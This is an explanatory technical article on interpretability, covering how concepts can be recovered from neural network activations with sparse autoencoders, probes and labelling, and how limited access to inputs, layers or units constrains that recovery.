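# Recovering concepts from the internal representations of neural networks under partial access

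## What is being recovered, and what partial access means

Concept recovery is the attempt to find out which human ideas a trained neural network represents internally, and where. It belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. The work is older than the current interest in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses early work by Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units, and by Elman, who in 1991 tracked a small network's hidden states as it processed a sentence word by word. Investigators often have access to only part of the network, and what they can conclude depends a good deal on which part.

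### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A neuron is a hidden unit. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form an activation vector, which corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give the example of the first ten layers of an image classifier, which take in an image and return an activation vector.

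A direction is a line in that space. To measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the products. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the vector extends 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2 along it. A neuron is the special case of a direction with one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

Nothing in the weights records what any neuron or direction stands for, because training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs without requiring any particular unit to mean a particular thing. The usual comparison is with a compiled computer program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to the program's binary code, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless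 to someone who does not know what x and y are, and reverse engineers generally do not have the variable names. They have to work out where each variable begins and ends in memory, and then what it holds. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the comparison is limited, because a compiled program once had source code, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the weights. So there may be no tidy list of names to recover.

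The numbering of units can also be uninformative for a mathematical reason. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes multiplying a network's word vectors by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M. The two changes cancel, so the new network gives the same output on every input, but each coordinate of the vectors now holds a different mixture of the old ones. Where this is possible, it makes little sense to ask what the 512th coordinate means, and one has to look for directions instead. It is possible in the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately are different, because the function makes the individual axes special. The paper calls this a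 privileged basis, and says that it encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Two hypotheses about where concepts lie

For labelling, a concept is a property that a person can name and that an input can have fully, partly or not at all, such as "is about a dog", "contains a date" or "praises somebody". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units people have no word for. Methods that end in a human label will miss or misdescribe those unnamed units.

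The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. An activation's projection onto that direction approximates how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. The strong version claims this for all concepts, and treats every activation vector as roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is its strength on that input. The weak version makes the claim for only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of probes and of steering along single directions, but counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, lead them to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

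A second hypothesis, superposition, offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. According to the hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since a concept that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of overlapping concepts. Sparsity limits this interference because two overlapping concepts seldom appear together if each appears in few inputs.

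Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had only two dimensions in which to store five concepts of unequal importance. When every concept was present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also reads as about 0.31 on each neighbour. Its readings on the other two directions are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero.

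It is therefore settled that superposition can occur, but Barez and colleagues say it remains a hypothesis as an explanation of what people see in large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Researchers also disagree about how polysemantic the neurons of language models are.

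### The families of method

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict, from activations, a concept that people have already labelled in the inputs. Dictionary learning searches for a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately the sum of a few of them. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active units, called latents, each with its own direction. Labelling from activations assigns a word or description to a component based on the inputs on which it fires. Plain-language description methods give a whole activation vector to a language model, which writes sentences describing what the vector represents.

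A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Dictionary learning needs no labels, but the directions it returns have no names, so researchers usually label them afterwards. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the object to be explained as anything in the network that yields one number per input. Under this definition, the same tests apply to neurons, directions and latents, so all three can count as components.

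### Four limits on access

Access to inputs matters first, because a network produces activations only when someone runs an input through it. A neuron that responds to Old Norse will look dead to an investigator whose texts are all in English. A probe needs inputs labelled for the concept in question. Dictionary learning doesn't need labels, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that the training data shape the dictionary, and that a growing dictionary takes in the most prevalent concepts first. All four families of method can thus be used with a poor sample of inputs, but they reveal nothing about whatever the sample leaves out. Access is more limited still when an investigator has stored activation vectors without the inputs that produced them. An SAE can still be trained on the vectors, but nobody can check which inputs activate its latents, so the latents can't be labelled.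 Probes can't be trained either, unless someone supplies concept labels with the vectors.

A second restriction limits which layers or units one can read. Probes, dictionary learning and labelling each work on a single layer, so one readable layer is enough to begin, but concepts that the network represents only in other layers will be missed. Less is lost in a transformer, because the residual stream at a given layer equals the initial representation of the input plus everything that the earlier layers have added. A late reading therefore includes their contributions, although only as a sum. More is lost when one can read only some of the neurons in a layer. One can still label the visible neurons, but one sees only the visible entries of each direction, so two concepts whose directions differ only in the hidden entries become indistinguishable. Probes and SAEs will still run on the visible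 neurons and may do well if the network spreads its concepts widely. A description model trained on complete vectors cannot take partial ones without retraining.

Some forms of partial access let an investigator read activations but not change them. Reading is enough to train a probe, fit a dictionary or label a neuron, but not to establish that the network uses what was found. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it, and an investigator who can only read activations can check only the first requirement. Testing causal relevance requires ablation, which means switching the component off and observing how the output changes, or some other alteration of the activations during a run. Gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, can estimate the same effect for many components at once with less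 computation. Plain-language description requires the most access of the method families here. The models that write the descriptions typically start as copies of the network under study, as Barez and colleagues report, so building one requires the weights, even if using the finished one requires only activation vectors.

Access is most limited when an investigator can see only outputs, and none of the four families then applies directly. The investigator can question the network and reason from its answers, or train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first, and examine the surrogate's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) warns that conclusions reached through surrogates carry lower confidence, and lists measuring their uncertainty as an open problem. Caution is justified because, as the cancelling matrices described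 above show, two networks can agree on every output and still differ in every coordinate. Some interfaces also return the probabilities behind each output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outsider can use these probabilities to work out such things as the length of the network's activation vectors. Knowing the length does not reveal what the entries mean. Most outsiders have similarly limited access, since the same paper finds that developers often restrict external evaluators to queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added.

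### White, grey and black boxes

Writers on auditing usually reduce these distinctions to three terms, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as follows. Black-box access lets a user design inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between, and may include the activations of inner neurons or only the output probabilities. The paper adds a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for access to training data, documentation and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

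Papers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations after an incident, use grey-box access to mean access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but not to the model's internals. An investigator with this access cannot train a probe, though grey-box access as Casper and colleagues define it sometimes makes that possible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically excludes them. The labels are therefore of little use for concept recovery unless one also knows which inputs, layers and interventions the access includes.

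### Precision and recall for one label

Suppose someone labels a component "mentions a legal contract". The component may fire on inputs that don't mention one, or stay inactive on inputs that do. The first error lowers label precision, which is the share of inputs with the labelled concept among those that make the component fire. The second lowers label recall, which is the share of inputs with the concept that make the component fire. Activations are numbers, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the component counts as firing. Raising the threshold usually raises precision, and it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

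Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs mention contracts, and the component fires on 200 inputs, 150 of which mention them. Label precision is 150/200 = 0.75. Label recall is 150/500 = 0.30, because the component misses 350 of the 500 inputs that mention contracts. Plain accuracy would obscure this low recall, since the component and the label agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 inputs, or 96%, and a component that never fired would still reach 95%.

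Label precision also depends on how common the concept is in the sample, so the limit on inputs can affect it. Suppose the component still fires on 30% of the inputs with the concept and on 50 of every 9,500 without it, but only 50 inputs in 10,000 contain the concept. It now fires correctly about 15 times and wrongly about 52 times. Label recall is still 0.30, but label precision has dropped from 0.75 to about 0.22, even though the network has not changed.

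An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why one needs both precision and recall. A neuron fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" has precision 1 and recall 1. "Animal" also has precision 1, since every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its recall is 0.5. "Dog" has recall 1 and precision 0.67. In a common test, people are shown only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so "pet" and "animal" score the same.

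Some of the original papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so their "recall" is label precision as defined here, and their "precision" is label recall. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which follows the same convention, a good interpretation should capture most of the activating text (recall) and separate it from text that does not activate the component (precision).

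### Precision and recall for a whole set of components

Recovery precision is the share of the components a method returns that match a concept the network represents. The rest are spurious, meaning they look meaningful but reflect the method, the data or chance. Recovery recall is the share of the concepts the network represents that the method finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) set an early goal for SAEs, that the dictionary contain a direction approximately equal to each true direction in the network. This goal requires perfect recovery recall but doesn't limit how many spurious directions the dictionary may also contain.

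The two levels are independent. A method could return ten components, each with a flawless label, from a network that represents a million concepts.

Computing recovery recall requires knowing how many concepts the network represents, and nobody knows this for a real network. Suppose a method returns 1,000 components and an investigator is certain that 600 of them match distinct real concepts. Recovery precision is 0.60. Recovery recall is 600 divided by the total number of concepts, so it is 0.60 if the network represents 1,000 concepts and 0.01 if it represents 60,000. Examining the components more closely will not reveal which total is correct, because the components are the same in both cases.

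There are only partial ways around this. A person can list concepts and count how many the method finds, but this measures recall only over the concepts they thought of. Another option is to run the method twice and estimate the total from the overlap, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This assumes that all concepts are equally easy to find. If dictionaries take in the most prevalent concepts first, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* holds, both runs will tend to find the same common concepts, and the estimate will be too low. Good reconstruction doesn't show that most concepts have been found either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with a known list of concepts. Three of them recovered only 7–9%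 of the concepts, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the activations.

The total number of concepts, which is the denominator of recall, is known only for artificial data of that kind. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) constructs activations from 16,384 known directions and recommends testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on them, because SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the unknown number of concepts. If each latent can match at most one concept, recovery recall in that test cannot exceed 25%, however well the SAE trains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that researchers use indirect scores for real language models instead, and reports that two of the six scores it audited could get worse as an SAE's training went on.

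The missing number depends on how a concept is defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature, their word for a concept as the network represents it: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They prefer the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. These definitions give different totals. The total also depends on the level of detail, since "golden retriever" may count as a separate concept from "dog" or as a detail of it. Even someone with every weight, every activation and the training data would have to settle what counts as a concept before calculating recovery recall.

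## What mathematics says about recovery from activations alone

An investigator with a layer's activation vectors but no concept labels can still look for the directions from which the network builds those vectors. For idealised networks, theorems show that this search has a single right answer under certain conditions. Real networks may meet those conditions only roughly, and the conditions are harder to meet when some units are hidden from the investigator or inputs are scarce.

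### Activations as sparse sums

The strong linear representation hypothesis can be written as f(x) = Az(x), where x is an input and f(x) is the activation vector it produces in a layer of d units. A is a table of numbers with a row for each unit and a column for each of the network's M concepts, and each column is that concept's direction. The list z(x) gives the strength of each concept on the input. Most of its entries are zero because a short text involves few of the concepts. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the nonzero entries would include tennis, the two players, England and a decisive victory.

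The investigator sees f(x) for many inputs but knows neither A nor z. Dictionary learning has to work out both at once, on the assumption that at most K of the M entries in z differ from zero. A sparse autoencoder with m latents does this in three steps, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write in roughly this form for an activation vector h:

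s = W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc

ẑ = Act(s)

ĥ = W_dec ẑ + b_dec

In the first line, the encoder centres the vector by subtracting b_pre, multiplies it by a table of weights and adds a bias, which yields one score per latent. The function Act then turns the scores into latent activations, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. Ideally, W_dec ends up close to A, and ẑ close to z.

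An SAE needs a rule that makes its latent activations sparse, and two are common. In the older one, Act is a ReLU and the loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent activations. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but also biases their strengths downwards. Suppose a single concept is present at strength 2 and the SAE already has its direction, with length 1. Training then minimises (2 − ẑ)² + λẑ, which gives ẑ = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the estimated strength is 1.8. The TopK rule avoids this bias by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest scores, applies a ReLU to them and sets the rest to zero, so at most k latents are active on any input. But someone has to choose k, and nobody knows how many concepts a real input contains.

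### Two explanations for the same activations

A low reconstruction loss doesn't show that the SAE has found A. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, so the loss can't be used to pick out the meaningful one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and give a small example in which the concepts are not identifiable.

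Suppose a layer produces only two activation patterns, u and v, each on half of the inputs. One explanation has two concepts, a and b. Concept a is present in three quarters of the inputs and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise. Concept b is present in the remaining quarter and always produces v. Pattern u then occurs with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and v with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. Another explanation has concepts c and d. Concept c is present in half of the inputs and always produces u, while d is present in the other half and always produces v. This also gives each pattern a probability of 1/2.

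No number of activations can distinguish the two explanations, but they lead to different readings of v. Someone who believes in a and b should consider them equally likely on seeing v, because each accounts for a quarter of all inputs. Someone who believes in c and d will be certain of d. Renaming the concepts doesn't remove this difference, since no renaming turns an even chance into a certainty. The explanations differ in where the randomness comes from, because a single concept produces varying activations in the first, while activations vary only because the concepts do in the second.

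A network's activations are normally a fixed function of its input, but the problem remains even when each combination of concepts produces exactly one vector. Squires and Ravikumar recount a classical case in which the strengths of two concepts, p and q, are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. The combinations (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 are also independent and normal, with the same spread. An investigator could take either pair to be the real concepts and fit the activations perfectly.

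Sparsity removes this particular ambiguity. If p and q are each absent from most inputs, a plot of one against the other looks like a cross, because most inputs that contain p or q contain only one of them. The combinations correspond to axes turned by 45 degrees, so describing a point on an arm of the cross takes both of them, but only one of the original pair. A rule that prefers short descriptions therefore selects the original pair.

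### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Activations alone never determine the order or scale of the columns of A. For example, doubling a column's length and halving the corresponding strengths leaves the activations unchanged. Neither ambiguity changes which inputs a component fires on, so neither affects its label, but the ambiguity in scale means that strengths of different concepts are not comparable. The theorems therefore concern uniqueness up to order and scale.

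The central condition, called the spark condition, comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, require that no two different K-sparse lists of strengths produce the same activation vector. Equivalently, any 2K columns of A must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The number is 2K because two K-sparse lists can differ in up to 2K places, and if they produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of those columns equal to zero. Given enough suitably varied inputs, the condition ensures that if a K-sparse dictionary has as many columns as A and reconstructs every activation vector exactly, it is A, up to the order and scale of the columns.

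The proof is short when each input contains one concept. With M inputs, one for each concept, the activation vectors are the columns of A. If another dictionary B also uses one column per input, each column of A must lie along the same line as some column of B. Two columns of A cannot match the same column of B, because they would then lie along the same line as each other, which the condition forbids. Since B has only M columns, each one matches exactly one column of A, so the two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. The proof is harder for larger K because one first has to work out which groups of columns correspond.

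Hillar and Sommer show that the guarantee holds given K + 1 random inputs for each possible combination of K concepts. With 1,000 concepts, 10 of them present at a time, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ inputs. Far fewer are probably enough, and they report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that on the order of d log d inputs are enough for a layer with exactly as many concepts as units. They also gave an efficient algorithm that provably finds the dictionary, given more inputs and a limit on how many concepts each input contains. Their result doesn't cover superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has units, which is the case that most interests people who study language models.

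These results don't guarantee that an SAE will find the right dictionary, even where it is unique. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly, and they leave open under what conditions training will find one. Squires and Ravikumar note that ordinary SAEs don't enforce the spark condition, although one can check a dictionary for it after training.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of what happens when an input contains too many concepts. Two units represent three concepts. The first concept has the direction (1, 0), and the other two have the opposite directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), like the opposed pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. An input contains the three concepts at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second unit's activation is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the activation vector is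 (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned all three directions perfectly assigns the concepts strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It underestimates the strongest concept and misses the next strongest, even though it reconstructs the activation vector exactly.

Cui and colleagues prove that such errors vanish as concepts become so rare that almost no input contains more than one. They also show that in less sparse cases an SAE can reach its lowest possible loss and still recover the concepts incorrectly. Their analysis uses a simplified SAE, with no biases or sparsity penalty and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. But the cancellation in the example does not depend on that simplification. Once 1.0 and −0.8 have summed to 0.2, the activation vector no longer contains the two numbers, so a more elaborate method could not recover them from it either.

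### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Hillar and Sommer compare A only with other matrices that have the same number of columns and the same limit K, but nobody knows either number for a real network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, addresses this problem, and its theorems are the strongest case so far that SAEs recover something real.

The theory assumes that a network has a true dictionary of M concepts, which the paper calls atomic features, and that at most K are active on any input. It also strengthens the spark condition slightly, requiring any combination of 2K columns to produce a vector whose length is at least a fixed fraction γ of the length of the list of strengths, rather than just a nonzero vector. Finally, it assumes that every combination of K concepts occurs, at richly varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that describes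 the activations exactly needs at least K concepts on some inputs. If it has fewer than M entries, it needs at least 2K on some inputs, and if it has the same M and K, it is the true dictionary up to reordering. Larger dictionaries with the same K remain possible, since they can include extra directions that are never active.

The paper gives an intuition for why a smaller vocabulary is such a disadvantage. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they need to describe a tree with no sidewalk beside it, which they must call a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". That takes two words where "tree" would have done, and their vocabulary is no smaller than if it had contained "tree" and "sidewalk".

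Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the network has concepts, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The paper's second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. The theorem ranks concepts by how often they occur in the training data. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain concept i and, for a dictionary with m entries, let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts ranked below the m-th. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers concept i if pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of latents or concepts. T(m) shrinks as m grows, so the guarantee for a larger dictionary still covers the common concepts and extends to rarer ones.

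This result assumes that the SAE uses the true K and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best achievable. It also assumes that each input contains exactly K concepts, whose strengths vary over a whole range. Finally, when one concept is present, every other concept must have a reasonable chance of being absent, because no method could separate two concepts that always occur together.

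The guarantee is also weak, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the concept ranked i occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i². T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for ranks up to about √(m/C). If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee that a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovers 64 concepts and one of 131,072 recovers 362, for recovery precisions of 1.6% and 0.3%. SAEs recovered a much larger share in the paper's simulations, so the low bound is probably due more to the limits of the proof than to those of SAEs.

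A third theorem covers hierarchies, which violate the assumption about absence because a text about dogs is always a text about pets. It shows that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the right inputs for the parent concept and for each child. However, the directions are no longer unique. One can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "dog" direction and raise the strength of "pet" to compensate, without changing any activation vector. This does not affect an investigator who labels latents by the inputs on which they fire, but one who wants to steer the network along the "dog" direction has several candidates.

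The hierarchical case also explains why broad SAE latents split into narrow ones as the dictionary grows, a familiar complaint. Suppose the network represents "pet", "dog" and "cat". If an SAE has only one latent for these concepts, it will fire on all pets. With two, the most efficient choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, each concept can have its own. The theory therefore predicts that a parent concept that lost its latent should regain one in a larger dictionary.

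### Testing the recovery principle

The theorems have testable implications, though they don't show that real networks have a true dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. The training data came from 90 million texts. They counted two latents as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

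If larger SAEs keep the features that smaller ones recover, latents from a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. When latents were matched by direction, 72.6% of those in the 4,096-latent SAE for the Gemini model had a match in each of the five larger sizes, as did 69.4% for the Nemotron model. Matching latents by the inputs on which they fired gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory requires.

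SAEs trained on different texts should also recover the same concepts when those concepts are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data, including one built from Wikipedia and another that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. For comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, produced at most 15% matches, with a median of 1%. The matches between SAEs are therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the texts.

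For hierarchies, they used labelled data on word beginnings, places and biological species, and scored each concept's best latent by F1, a kind of average of label precision and label recall. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Lost parents also returned, as predicted. This example from the Gemini model shows the label recall of the SAE's latent for "begins with a", separately for four second letters.

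| Latents in the SAE | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At the middle size, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the general latent missed most of those inputs. However, the larger SAEs had 128 latents active at a time, versus 32 for the two smaller sizes in the table. When the researchers allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. An overly strict sparsity rule, more than dictionary size, may therefore be the main reason broad concepts go missing.

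These results count against the view that SAE latents are mostly accidents of size and data. That view rests partly on the finding that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often learn different latents. The results are weaker evidence that the latents match the network's own concepts, because all the SAEs had the same design. If that design tends to produce a certain kind of spurious direction, the direction will persist across sizes too. About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist. Some of those the paper examined were mixtures, such as a latent that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which the largest SAE separated. The tests covered only the final vectors of embedding models, and the paper suggests testing the residual streams of other language models next.

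### The cost of hidden units

Hiding some of a layer's units removes their rows from A, so the investigator sees f_V(x) = A_V z(x), where A_V contains only the rows for the visible units. The strengths z(x) are unchanged, so the question is whether the shortened columns still satisfy the spark condition.

For example, a layer with three units might represent "is in French" with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), "is a legal text" with (0.6, 0, −0.8), and "contains a date" with (0, 1, 0). When all three units are visible, a French text at strength 2 gives (1.2, 0, 1.6) and a legal text at the same strength gives (1.2, 0, −1.6). If the third unit is hidden, both texts give (1.2, 0), and so does a French legal text with each concept at strength 1. Any dictionary learned from the visible units will therefore contain one direction for the two concepts. The latent for that direction will fire on both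 French texts and legal texts, so it will look polysemantic even though the network has a separate direction for each concept. If the two concepts are equally common and seldom occur together, labeling the latent with either one will give a precision of about 0.5. Hiding the third unit doesn't affect "contains a date", because its direction has no component there, but if its direction were (0, 0, 1), it would not be recoverable from the visible units.

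This happens whenever the visible parts of two directions are parallel, even if they aren't equal, because scale is never recoverable. Nearly parallel parts are also a problem, because telling them apart requires more precise reconstruction than an SAE achieves. They make γ smaller in the recovery principle, which makes its guarantee less useful.

The spark condition also sets a minimum number of visible units. With r units visible, at most r columns can be linearly independent, so the condition fails whenever r is less than 2K. If inputs contain up to 50 concepts, uniqueness in this sense requires at least 100 visible units, but it may not require many more. Hillar and Sommer cite the standard result that for randomly chosen directions the condition holds once r exceeds a constant times K log(M/K). With 100,000 concepts and up to 50 in each input, K log(M/K) is about 380. If the constant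 is small, an investigator could in principle recover every concept without seeing most of a layer of 4,096 units.

That conclusion depends on each concept's direction involving many units. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment designed to meet this requirement. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half as many numbers, each of which mixed all the pixels. Dictionary learning on the compressed patches gave directions that looked like noise, but their strengths matched those learned from the full patches. By correlating the strengths with the original patches, the researchers recovered the familiar dictionary of small striped patterns. Similarly, an investigator with partial access may find the visible fragment of a direction unintelligible but can still label the latent from the inputs on which it fires. If a network instead keeps a concept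 in a single neuron and that neuron is hidden, no amount of data from the other units in the layer will recover the concept.

### The cost of scarce inputs

Suppose a concept occurs in a share p of inputs, and the investigator draws n inputs independently. Each input lacks the concept with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If a concept occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 10,000 will miss it with probability e^(−1), or 37%. The risk falls to 5% with 30,000 inputs and to 1% with 46,000.

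Finding every concept takes more inputs than finding any particular one. If M concepts each have frequency p, a sample of n inputs misses M·e^(−np) of them on average, and this number falls to 1 when n = (log M)/p. With 16,000 concepts that each occur once in 10,000 inputs, that takes about 97,000 inputs. Spielman and colleagues use the same reasoning, from the coupon collector's problem, to show that no method can succeed with substantially fewer inputs, because the data contain no information about a direction that never contributes to an activation vector.

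A single appearance of a concept is also not enough to find its direction, because the investigator must see it apart from the concepts that usually accompany it. If a concept appears in 10 inputs of the sample, and a companion is absent from one in ten such inputs on average, the probability that the sample never shows the concept without its companion is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The investigator would then mistake the concept for a special case of the companion, as "dog" is of "pet", and could not determine its direction. An undersized SAE makes recovery harder still, because the recovery principle guarantees recovery only for concepts that are common compared with everything the SAE leaves out.

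In all of these formulas, p is the frequency in the investigator's own source of inputs, so a larger n does not help with concepts missing from that source. The formulas also assume independent inputs. A million words from a few hundred contracts will contain far fewer distinct concepts than a million independent words would.

### Concepts that form curves

Temperature, the days of the week and the years of a century don't fit well with the assumption made so far, that a concept is a single direction with a strength. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that networks represent many such concepts as manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes. They fed Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, and examined the residual stream at layer 19. Days of the week lay on a ring, and colours lay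 on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

One way an SAE can represent a curve is to use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinates. A ring lies in a plane, so such a group can locate every day on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, and prove that it occurs for a shape that lies in k dimensions when the dictionary contains k directions that span the same space, no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more, and the reconstruction error is small. For a ring, k is 2 and the similarity limit is 1/3. The proof applies to an ideal method of finding the latents' strengths, and an SAE's one-step encoder may do worse.

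The alternative is to cover the curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Zhang and colleagues explain geometrically why the curvature makes this easy. A latent with a ReLU fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if some flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. On a straight line running from cold through mild to hot, no single boundary isolates "mild". If the line is bent into an arc, one flat boundary can separate the middle stretch from both ends. Single latents can therefore detect particular temperatures when the network represents temperature along a curve.

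Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found that the latents neither captured shapes cleanly nor divided them neatly into stretches. The share of a shape that the latents could account for kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies. They call this dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the final digit, and others that followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives an example for temperature, where one latent is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another covers extreme heat. Both labels may be accurate, but anyone searching the latents one at a time for "temperature" would find only fragments, each with high label precision and low label recall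 for the whole concept.

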